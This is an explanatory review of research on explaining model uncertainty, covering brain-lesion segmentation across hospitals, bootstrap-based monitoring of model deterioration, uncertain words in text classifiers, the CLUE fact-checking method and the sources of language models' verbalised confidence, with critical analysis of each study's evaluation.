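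Thuy and Benoit then referred the students with the most uncertain predictions to a hypothetical human expert. On the Greek course, the ensemble reached about 95% accuracy on the students it kept, but only after referring 95% of all students. Dropout reached 80% accuracy at the same point, and the single network did not improve at all. The researchers also measured how often the system made the right decision, which meant keeping a correct prediction or referring a wrong one. The ensemble did so for 80% of students when it referred 80% of them. Referring everyone would have been right for 69%, so the uncertainty estimates were still useful even though most of the predictions were wrong.

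Whether uncertainty estimates remain useful when the data change therefore depends partly on how researchers compute them. The Lausanne scores also came from an ensemble and were still related to error, though less strongly than in Basel.

Thuy and Benoit call uncertainty estimation itself a form of explanation because it helps people judge when to trust a prediction. But it does not identify the cause of the uncertainty. A rise in epistemic uncertainty suggests that the Greek course's students differ from the programming students, but a course adviser could not tell from it whether they differ in their clicks or their ages.

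An early attempt to go further concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) estimated a network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They found that this method captured uncertainty better than simpler alternatives and that referring uncertain cases for further examination could improve diagnosis. According to Molchanova and colleagues, they also examined how the uncertainty related to clinical evaluations and unfamiliar inputs, which gave a qualitative account of its causes. Such an account can reveal which kinds of image make a network unsure, but it does not predict how uncertain the network will be about each image, so researchers cannot score it on a second dataset as they can a regression.

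### Other reasons for the drop in Lausanne

Differences in annotation probably explain some of the network's apparent errors. In their 2026 study of lesion segmentation, Molchanova and colleagues report that doctors at the Basel hospital outlined lesions on the type of scan that the network receives. Doctors at the Lausanne hospital searched for lesions on three types of scan, and a trained technician then drew the outlines. Lausanne's doctors may have found lesions that the network missed because they are barely visible on the one type of scan it receives.

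Annotation cannot explain why the regression fits worse in Lausanne, though. The uncertainty score depends only on how the five networks' outlines overlap, and segmentation quality is the only feature that uses the Lausanne annotators' outlines. Without that feature, R² falls from 0.414 in Basel to 0.278 in Lausanne. This drop of 0.136 is nearly as large as the 0.156 drop with all features.

Annotation may still be part of the reason that segmentation quality explained less of the network's uncertainty in Lausanne. In the average Lausanne patient, 47% of the lesions the network marked overlapped no annotated lesion, compared with 24% in Basel. These unmatched lesions all have a segmentation quality of zero, so quality cannot explain why the network was more uncertain about some of them than others.

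The number of lesions does not explain the drop well either, since the regression used 273 lesions from Lausanne and 284 from the Basel test patients. But the Lausanne data seem to include second scans of patients, taken two years after the first, so some lesions may appear twice. That would make the sample less varied than its size suggests.

That leaves noisier uncertainty estimates and changed relations between features and uncertainty as the more likely causes. Researchers could distinguish them by training a second ensemble on the Basel patients and comparing its uncertainty scores with the first ensemble's. If the two ensembles agreed much less in Lausanne than in Basel, that would mean the scores had become noisier. If they agreed equally well, that would mean the uncertainty in Lausanne had consistent causes that the features or the linear regression had missed. A random forest again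 did worse than the linear regression, with an R² of 0.184, but as in Basel, this does not rule out curved relations.

Training on several hospitals might make a network less sensitive to a change of hospital. In the 2026 study, researchers trained networks on scans from Basel, Lausanne and a centre in the United States, then tested them in Louvain on a scanner from another manufacturer. The F1 score, which combines the share of annotated lesions found with the share of the network's marked lesions that are correct, was 0.64 on new scans from the training hospitals and 0.50 in Louvain. The score of the network trained only on Basel fell from 0.73 to 0.40 in Lausanne. This comparison is rough because the patients and hospitals differ. The scores also measure only detection, and a network that finds lesions more reliably at a new hospital may still be unsure about them for new reasons.

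### Would human reasons transfer better?

Explanations that match human reasons might transfer better to new hospitals, because a small lesion is hard to see on any scanner, whereas a quirk of one scanner's images may disappear at the next hospital. Molchanova and colleagues did not test this, and their results are mixed. The surface-to-volume ratio matches the doctors' doubts about small and thin lesions, and it mattered at both hospitals. Segmentation quality, which no doctor could give as a reason, became less important. But overlap with grey matter also corresponds to a reason that doctors gave, and its correlation with uncertainty almost vanished in Lausanne.

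The surface-to-volume ratio may also persist for reasons that have little to do with why people are uncertain. The geometry of the uncertainty score penalises small lesions wherever the scans come from, so the ratio should transfer well whether or not doctors find such lesions difficult.

A direct test would compare two lists of features, one based on reasons that doctors gave and the other on properties that none of them mentioned. Researchers would choose lists that predicted uncertainty equally well in Basel, then apply each list's regression unchanged at several other hospitals and compare how much accuracy each lost. Testing at only one other hospital would not be enough, because its data might fit one list better by chance. Researchers should also exclude features linked to the uncertainty score by geometry alone.

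Doctors' reasons for being uncertain can also change between hospitals. A lesion with low contrast on one type of scan may not leave a doctor in doubt if the hospital has another type that shows it clearly. An explanation of the network's uncertainty could therefore transfer perfectly to a new hospital but match the doctors' reasons there less well.

### Finding out why a deployed model is getting worse

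The Lausanne regressions explain why the network was more uncertain about some lesions than others. An engineer running a deployed model may instead want to know why its uncertainty has risen since last month. She often cannot measure the model's errors because the true answers arrive late or never, so a rise in uncertainty may be the first sign that its predictions are getting worse.

Most monitoring tools compare new inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a column in the two datasets. Mougan and Nielsen (2022) argue in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* that such tests raise false alarms. If a column of random numbers shifts, the test detects a change even though the column is unrelated to the answer. They propose monitoring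 the model's uncertainty and attributing it to particular columns.

They measure uncertainty by the width of a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their method works for any model that predicts a number:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples, each made by picking examples from the training data at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. On average, a sample contains 63.2% of the different examples.
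2. Fit the model to each sample.
3. For a new input, collect all the fitted models' predictions and record how far each lies from their average.
4. Estimate how large the model's errors usually are by combining each model's errors on examples in its sample with its errors on the examples left out.
5. Add the deviations from step 3 to the errors from step 4, and take the range that covers the chosen share of the sums.

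Errors on examples in the sample are too small, because the model has seen them. Errors on the others tend to be too large, because the model has trained on fewer distinct examples than the full data contain. The weight on the left-out examples is

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 r),

where r measures overfitting. It is the gap between the two errors, divided by the gap between the error on seen examples and the error of a model whose predictions are unrelated to the answers. If the errors are 2 on seen examples, 6 on left-out examples and 10 for unrelated predictions, r is 4/8 = 0.5 and w is 0.77. The combined error is 0.23 × 2 + 0.77 × 6, or about 5.1.

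The errors from step 4 are the same for every input, so the interval's width changes only when the fitted models disagree more or less. The method therefore detects changes in epistemic uncertainty. If a new sensor made one column noisier but left its typical values unchanged, the models might disagree no more than before. The intervals would then stay the same width even though the predictions had got worse.

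Mougan and Nielsen first tested their intervals on data like the training data, using eight public datasets on subjects such as bicycle hire and concrete strength. For decision trees, the share of true answers inside the intervals differed from the intended share by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The average difference was 7.8 points for MAPIE, another method, and 20.7 points for the older bootstrap method they had set out to improve. For linear regression, the three methods did about equally well.

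To create shifted data with known answers, they sorted each dataset by one column, divided it into thirds, and trained a model on only the middle third. They moved through the sorted data in windows of 50 examples and compared each monitoring signal with the model's true error. After putting both on a standard scale, they calculated the average absolute difference, so lower is better. If a signal were unrelated to the error and both followed bell curves, the difference would be about 1.13.

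| Model | Mougan and Nielsen's intervals | MAPIE intervals | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Poisson regression | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Their intervals had the best average for five of the six models, although some of the leads are small. For random forests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did much better than their method, though they call the two on par. Results for neural networks also varied widely between datasets. The difference was 0.41 on data about chemicals that are toxic to fish and 1.50 on data about aircraft wing noise. A value that high suggests that uncertainty tended to fall where the error rose. An engineer who relied on an attribution of that uncertainty would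 look for the wrong problem.

### Attributing the rise

To attribute uncertainty to the input columns, Mougan and Nielsen fitted a second model that predicts the first model's uncertainty from those columns, then used Shapley values to divide the second model's output among them. Molchanova and colleagues later took a similar approach, fitting a regression to the uncertainty about lesions, but they used the regression's weights as the explanation.

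Mougan and Nielsen tested this on house prices. They trained a neural network on living area, basement area and a column of random numbers. They then increased all three by five standard deviations and fitted a second model, which predicted the network's uncertainty well (R² = 0.94). Statistical tests detected a shift in all three columns. The second model's Shapley values were large for the two areas and small for the random numbers, as the researchers had hoped.

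This result is sensible, but it does not quite explain the rise. The researchers fitted the second model only to the shifted houses, which had all moved by the same amount. That model could learn why the network was more uncertain about one shifted house than another, but it had no unshifted houses for comparison.

In another test, with artificial data, they apparently included both original and shifted records. The answer depended on the square of one column and the plain value of a second, while a third had no effect. These columns received 86%, 12% and 1% of the total attribution. But all three had again been shifted together, by about 30 standard deviations. Almost any split of the attribution among them would fit the rise in uncertainty equally well, so the second model had to rely on small differences between records within each group. Shifting one column at a time would show directly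 how much each raises the uncertainty.

It is also debatable whether a column of random numbers should get no credit. Each fitted model gives such a column a slightly different weight by chance. If the weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, the column adds little disagreement between models when its value is near zero, but at a value of 5 its contributions to the prediction range from −0.5 to 0.5. In linear regression with independent columns on the same scale, the weight of a useless column varies about as much from sample to sample as the weight of a useful one. A faithful attribution may therefore have to include the random column, even though a person who knows how the data arose would call it irrelevant. As in the tests with planted noise, the expected answer is based on how the data were generated rather than on the model.

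The same difficulty would arise if researchers tried to explain a general rise in uncertainty between Basel and Lausanne. They could pool the lesions from both hospitals, put the features on a common scale and fit a single explanation. But brightness, resolution and the mix of patients all changed together, so researchers might mistake an effect of resolution for one of brightness. Scanning the same patients on both machines would at least separate the effects of the scanner and its settings from those of the patients.

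## Reviews and fact-checks: words and conflicting evidence that lower confidence

Researchers can test how a word affects a network's uncertainty about a text by deleting the word and running the model again, whereas separating the causes of uncertainty about brain scans might require a second scanner. Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, used deletion to find "uncertain words", which lower a text classifier's confidence.

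They studied two language models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on three tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic, and whether a US senator's tweet was Democratic or Republican.

### Reading an explanation from the bottom

An explanation of a prediction usually highlights the words that count most toward the answer. The same calculation also shows which words count against it, and Chen and colleagues use these to explain the uncertainty. For the invented sentence "A slow start, but a wonderful film", the method works as follows:

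1. Calibrate the classifier with temperature scaling and classify the sentence. Suppose it answers "positive" with a probability of 0.70.
2. Delete one word at a time and record the new probability of "positive".
3. Subtract the new probability from 0.70 to get the word's score.
4. Sort the words by score. The words at the top explain the label, and those at the bottom with negative scores are the uncertain words.
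5. Delete the uncertain words and check how far the confidence rises.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.25 | +0.45 |
| but | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| film | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| slow | 0.88 | −0.18 |

The label comes from "wonderful", and "slow" explains most of the uncertainty. A person who hesitated over this sentence would probably give "slow" as the reason too. In an example from the paper, a model classified a review as positive with 69% confidence, and deleting "dreadful" and "hard" raised its confidence to 93%.

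Overlapping causes can hide each other, as with the blurred photograph of a wolf. If the sentence began "A slow, dull start", deleting "slow" would leave "dull", and the model's confidence might hardly change. Chen and colleagues therefore also used Shapley values, which they estimated from 200 random subsets of the other words.

Both versions explain low confidence, which is the same as high entropy only if there are two possible answers. With three, confidence and entropy can rise together. If the probabilities change from (0.60, 0.40, 0) to (0.62, 0.19, 0.19), the model becomes slightly more confident in its answer, and the entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.34 bits.

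The method also assumes that uncertainty comes from words that count against the answer, but a lack of evidence can cause it too. For example, a classifier should be unsure about the review "I saw this film on Tuesday" because the review contains no opinion.

### Which words lower confidence?

Chen and colleagues deleted the ten lowest-scoring words from each of 1,000 reviews, and five from each of 1,000 comments and 1,000 tweets. Model confidence rose, and more so when words were scored by Shapley values than by deleting them one at a time. The test is partly circular, because the method picks words whose deletion raises confidence. Chen and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that confidence can rise as words are removed, even when the remaining words give little information about the answer.

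Many of the words identified as making RoBERTa uncertain about film reviews contradicted its classification, such as "great" in a review it classified as negative. Negations such as "not" and "no" were also common. People would probably give both as reasons for doubt.

The match is worse for tweets. The words most strongly associated with BERT's uncertainty about Democratic tweets included "the", "a", "is" and "for". Few people would cite these, so they may belong to the explainability gap. But the measure of association favours frequent words, which may be the main reason these rank high.

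One tweet welcomed a plastics company's expansion in West Virginia. BERT classified it as Democratic with 64% confidence, and deleting two words raised its confidence to 95%. Most readers would probably be unsure because nothing in the tweet indicates a party, and deleting words wouldn't make them more certain.

Deleting "uncertain words" can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. RoBERTa gave a 71% probability that a comment beginning with an obscene insult was not toxic. Deleting two such words raised this to 94%, so they may have been evidence that the comment was toxic.

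### What the human evaluation measured

Chen and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assess explanations for 30 texts per combination of model and dataset, with five workers assessing each explanation. The workers first saw the important words highlighted and guessed the model's label. They then saw the model's prediction and probability, with two or three uncertain words highlighted, and judged whether deleting those words would raise the probability. The table shows how often they were right.

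| Model and dataset | Label, single deletions | Confidence, single deletions | Label, Shapley values | Confidence, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 63% | 87% | 68% | 88% |
| BERT, comments | 60% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| BERT, tweets | 67% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 67% | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, comments | 80% | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 63% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

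Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels. With single deletions, people averaged 81% on confidence and 67% on labels. With Shapley values, the gap was smaller (82% and 79%), and people did worse on confidence for both sets of tweets.

The two tasks are also hard to compare. Deleting uncertain words tends, by definition, to raise confidence, so the right answer to the second question should almost always have been "yes". Someone who answered "yes" every time without looking at the highlights might have beaten every score in the table. Always giving the same answer would not work for labels, because both labels occur. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the right answer to the second question was "no".

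Most evaluators (71%) wanted to see uncertainty explanations as well as label explanations, but they might have been just as interested in unfaithful explanations.

The evaluators also judged that 72.6% of the uncertainty explanations identified words that largely limited the model's confidence. This comes closer to measuring whether the model's reasons match people's, because it suggests that people usually found the highlighted words a plausible reason for doubt. But the evaluators were judging how the words would affect the model's confidence, and they saw the highlights first. Someone who sees "slow" highlighted in a review may accept it as the problem even if she would have picked "overlong" herself.

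As with the bird photographs, a stricter test would have people mark what made them hesitate before they see any highlights.

### When two pieces of evidence disagree

In fact-checking, uncertainty can come from a conflict between documents. One study may support a claim and another contradict it, although each is clear on its own. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed CLUE (conflict- and agreement-aware language-model uncertainty explanations), a method that has a language model explain its uncertainty in terms of such conflicts. CLUE is unrelated to the image method of the same name. The final version of their paper, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, was published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

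The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the predictive entropy over the three answers.
2. Find pairs of phrases from different texts that the model connects. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which calculates how much weight words give to one another. CLUE takes the head in the last layer that matters most for the answer, and groups words with strong mutual weights into phrases.
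3. Have another model, GPT-4o, label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Give the original model the three pairs with the most weight, along with three worked examples. It states its verdict and then explains how the pairs affect its confidence.

Suppose the claim is "Vitamin D prevents colds". One trial found fewer colds among people who took vitamin D, and a second found no difference. CLUE might pair "prevents colds" with "fewer colds" as an agreement, and "fewer colds" with "no difference" as a conflict. The model's explanation could then be that it predicts "supports" with low confidence because the trials disagree.

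A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and rescales the weights. A head's weight on the phrases would rise from 20% to 96%, for example. Sun and colleagues selected these heads by switching off each head in turn and measuring how much the entropy changed.

CLUE instead picks phrases from an attention head that matters for the answer, and those phrases may have little effect on the entropy. GPT-4o also assigns the labels "agree" and "disagree", so an explanation may describe a conflict that GPT-4o detected but the original model did not.

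Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% of them correctly. Of the 21 wrong labels, 13 appeared in the model's explanations. In 35 pairs, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D".

### Does the explanation mention what changes the entropy?

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted a test that Siegel and colleagues had designed for explanations of predictions. Their version, Entropy-CCT (for correlational counterfactual test), inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. It records how much the entropy changes, in either direction, and whether the model's explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the words that change the entropy most.

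The score is the correlation between the two:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] · √(q(1 − q)),

where M₁ is the average change for inserted words that the explanations mention, M₀ is the average for those they omit, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and q is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention.

Here is an invented example with four insertions into the claim about vitamin D:

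| Altered text | Change in entropy | Model A mentions the word | Model B mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rarely* prevents | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| *synthetic* vitamin D | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| *purple* colds | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| *loudly* prevents | 0.05 | No | Yes |

For model A, the average change is 0.25 for the words it mentions and 0.05 for the others. The standard deviation is 0.106 and q is 0.5, so the score is (0.20 / 0.106) × 0.5, or 0.94. Model B mentions exactly the wrong words and scores −0.94.

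Sun and colleagues tested three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They used 600 claims from HealthVer, which pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and 600 from DRUID, whose claims and evidence are closer to those in everyday fact-checking. For the baseline, they prompted the model to find the influential pairs itself.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
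|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

By this measure, CLUE's explanations were more faithful than the baseline's every time, and steering always helped. But they were still far from faithful, because even at the best score, 0.102, the size of the entropy change accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether an explanation mentioned a word.

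CLUE scored significantly above zero in four of the six cases with steering and in two without it. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat all 7,200 insertions in a dataset as independent even though each claim received 12 of them.

The choice of model may matter more than the method. When Sun and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason step by step, the baseline scored 0.12 on HealthVer, higher than any score in the table. CLUE scored 0.16, and CLUE with steering scored 0.18.

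### What Entropy-CCT can miss

The test does not check whether a word made the model more or less certain. An explanation would pass even if it cited "rarely" as a reason for uncertainty when the word had made the model more certain. It would also pass if it only repeated the word while quoting the claim.

Random insertions are also a strange substitute for conflicting evidence. A model could mention an inserted "purple" whenever that word made a difference and still invent its account of why two trials disagree. It could also correctly attribute its uncertainty to the trials but score badly because it leaves out inserted adjectives.

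Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the CLUE paper, discusses a more basic objection to tests of this kind. These tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because they do not check whether the same internal computation produced the answer and the explanation. Researchers also have no answer key for checking the tests themselves.

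CLUE also explains only one kind of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues note that a model may instead be unsure because it lacks knowledge, the evidence is insufficient, or the evidence contradicts what it learned in training. Even in these cases, CLUE's prompt instructs the model to explain its uncertainty through the three pairs of phrases, so the explanation may omit the actual cause.

### Did readers prefer these explanations?

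Sun and colleagues asked 12 people to rank explanations of 40 claims. For each claim, the participants saw one explanation from the baseline and one from each version of CLUE. They ranked CLUE first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, compared with 28% and 33% for the baseline.

The figures for CLUE seem to combine its two versions, which would inflate its apparent win. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put CLUE first 67% of the time and the baseline 33%. The result for overall quality is almost exactly what chance would produce.

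The average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, also differ little. For helpfulness, they were 2.03 for the baseline, 1.89 for CLUE and 1.87 for CLUE with steering. For overall quality, they were 1.97, 1.91 and 1.93.

The participants hardly agreed with each other either. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. They describe the agreement as moderate to low, but 16 of the 20 values were below 0.1.

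Sun's thesis describes a later study in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty or no explanation, and could open two pieces of evidence. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in usefulness. Most participants (64%) opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and Sun suggests that easy access to the evidence may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

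Neither study measured whether the model's reasons for uncertainty matched the evidence people use. Participants judged whether the explanations were helpful, but nobody asked them what made a claim hard to judge before showing them the model's reasons.

### Reasons that annotators wrote themselves

Natural language inference resembles fact-checking. Given one sentence, the premise, annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations that annotators gave for their answers on 122 pairs of sentences, with at least ten explanations per pair.

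LiveNLI's annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper on the dataset, points out that many older datasets had people justify a label that previous work had treated as correct. Anyone who disagreed with the label would have to defend a view they did not hold.

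Jiang and colleagues found that people interpreted the same sentences in systematically different ways, and sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, which a count of the labels would not show. Suppose the premise is "The museum is open most days" and the hypothesis is "The museum is open on Mondays". One person might choose "neutral" because "most days" may not include Monday, and another because many museums close on Mondays. A third might choose "entailment" because Monday is probably one of those days.

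*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the explanations in the LiveNLI and VariErr datasets into categories such as "absence of mention" and "pragmatic". One LiveNLI annotator chose "neutral" because "The statement is nonsensical." Missing information can lead to the same label, though it is a very different problem.

An annotator may have been sure of the label she explains, so these explanations don't necessarily give reasons for doubt. Like the votes on photographs, they are better evidence of why people disagree than of why any one person is unsure.

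Jiang and colleagues also gave language models a few examples and had them write explanations. Some explanations were valid and informative, but others were implausible and did not support the label. The experiment shows how well models can justify a label, but not whether their reasons for being uncertain match the annotators'.

There is some evidence that the phrase pairs CLUE uses resemble people's choices. Sun reports that pairs found with this technique agree well with the parts of a text that annotators mark as relevant, although the annotators marked evidence for a label, not reasons to doubt it. The pairs did worse on one test of faithfulness, which checks whether removing them lowers the model's confidence.

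LiveNLI would allow a more direct comparison. For each of its 122 items, researchers could find the words or phrase pairs that make the model uncertain and check whether the annotators' explanations refer to them. In the museum example, "most" would match the first person's reason. "Mondays" would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned that museums often close then, or it might have seen few examples with that word. Changing "museum" to "supermarket" could help distinguish these explanations. If the model's uncertainty fell, it had probably learned something about museums.

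## Language models: where stated confidence comes from

Most people who use a language model never see its predictive entropy. To learn how unsure it is, they have to ask, and the model replies with a phrase such as "fairly sure" or a number such as 90%. The model generates this stated confidence like any other text, so it may have learned what to say from how people write about confidence rather than from how often its own answers are right.

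Stated confidence is often too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Overconfidence also varies with the response format. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

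### Tracing confidence back to training texts

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. Their method, TracVC (for "tracing verbalized confidence"), works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. Then ask for the probability that the answer is correct and record the number.
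2. Search the training data for the ten texts whose wording best matches the question and answer (content texts).
3. Search for the ten texts whose wording best matches the request for a probability and the number the model gave (confidence texts).
4. Estimate how much each text influenced the stated confidence.
5. Compare every content text with every confidence text and count which has more influence.

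The estimate in step 4 relies on gradients. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, and the gradient lists how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The influence of a training text d is

ψ(d) = (g_d · g_t) / (‖g_d‖ ‖g_t‖),

where g_d is the gradient for the training text and g_t is the gradient for the test text, which consists of the question, the answer, the request and the stated confidence. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96, so a training step that improves the model's prediction of one text should also improve its prediction of the other. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0, so training on one should make no difference to the other.

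The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs that content texts win divided by the number that confidence texts win. With ten texts of each kind, there are 100 pairs per question. If content texts win 60 and confidence texts win 40, the ratio is 1.5.

TracVC needs access to a model's training data, so Xia and colleagues used open models. They tested four models and seven earlier checkpoints of those models, 11 in all. They used 1,000 questions from each of four collections and 817 from a fifth, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table shows the ratios over all five collections for the three models whose pre-training data they could also search.

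| Model | Ratio | Pairs won by content texts | Ratio without the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

OLMo2-13B has the lowest ratio, which is below 1 on all five collections. Larger models are therefore not necessarily better grounded in content, though this conclusion rests on only one model with more than 8 billion parameters.

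For OLMo2-13B, the ratio was significantly higher on questions it answered correctly. The smaller OLMo models did not show this pattern. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B had seen relevant texts during training and relied on them. The search method could also produce the pattern, because real texts contain a question's subject together with the right answer more often than with a wrong one. The search would therefore find better content texts for correct answers, whatever the model relied on.

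Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat model, had mixed effects. Training on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for verifiably correct answers, raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo2 models. These stages generally did not move a model's ratio across 1.

### Has the model only learned to sound confident?

Xia and colleagues conclude that language models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it.

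The last column of the table casts doubt on this conclusion, because the ratios hardly changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the test text. They regard this as a sign that the method is robust. But a measure of what influenced the stated confidence should depend on that confidence, and this one seems to depend mostly on the question, the answer and the request.

Shared wording may also raise the influence score. Xia and colleagues calculated gradients only for the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. A text normally affects only the embeddings of the words it contains, so a training text's score comes mainly from words it shares with the test text, although it also depends on how the model uses those words. The request contains words such as "probability" and "correct" for every question, and a longer request might well have favoured the confidence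 texts. The request's wording can't explain why the two OLMo2 models differ, since both received the same request.

A text can also share a question's wording without containing evidence for the answer. An article about Alcatraz may match a question about who escaped from the prison but name no escapees. Conversely, a training dialogue in which an assistant is 95% sure of France's capital and 30% sure of a minor poet's birthplace would count as a confidence text for most questions, but it could teach a model when confidence is justified.

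Even the direction of the result depends on the summary measure. For OLMo2-13B, confidence texts won more pairs, but content texts had higher average influence. For OLMo-7B, the most influential text was a confidence text more than half the time, although the model's ratio is above 1. Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence scores are noisy and sometimes poorly predict what would happen if a model were retrained, so they calculate the ratio over many questions and do not use it to judge single ones. They compared the ratio with accuracy but not with calibration, so we don't know whether models with low ratios are more overconfident.

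A better test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with the confidence texts and one without, and compare how well each copy's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The result might not apply to commercial models, which are much larger and trained on secret data.

### How a model arrives at the number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied the computation inside a trained model. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. The model read a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

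The activations at the line break nevertheless affected the rating. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which the model had low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The same replacement one position later had no such effect. In another experiment, they cut the connection between the question and answer and the position where the model gives its rating. The rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Cutting the connection to the line break instead changed it in about 21%. The model therefore seems to compute its confidence as soon as it has written the answer, and to retrieve it when asked for a rating. Most ratings stayed the same even without the connection to the line break, so the information probably reaches the rating by other routes too.

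The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just repeating those probabilities. Their experiments show where the judgement forms, but they don't establish which evidence it uses, because the extra variation could come from anything the activations contain, such as the type of question or the fame of the person it is about.

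Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and asked for the confidence again. In some cases, the model stated much lower confidence in the right answer than in its own wrong one. The researchers traced these cases to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Removing the connections they found eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

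Adjusting the ten most important components also improved calibration. On one question set, the calibration error of a Llama model fell from 0.570 to 0.018. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell from 0.495 to 0.161. But a model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160. The adjustment may have lowered the model's confidence in nearly all its answers without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

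Stated confidence also responds to things that few people would accept as evidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared a model's confidence in the same partial solution with and without additional context, and found that it was lower on average without the context. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that phrases such as "wait perhaps" in a model's reasoning were correlated with higher confidence, and "calculate" and "total number" with lower confidence. A person who wrote "wait, perhaps" would usually be less sure. These are only correlations, and "calculate" may simply indicate an arithmetic problem, where lower confidence might be justified.

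### Familiar names and the "cannot answer" response

One internal signal resembles a human reason for doubt. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

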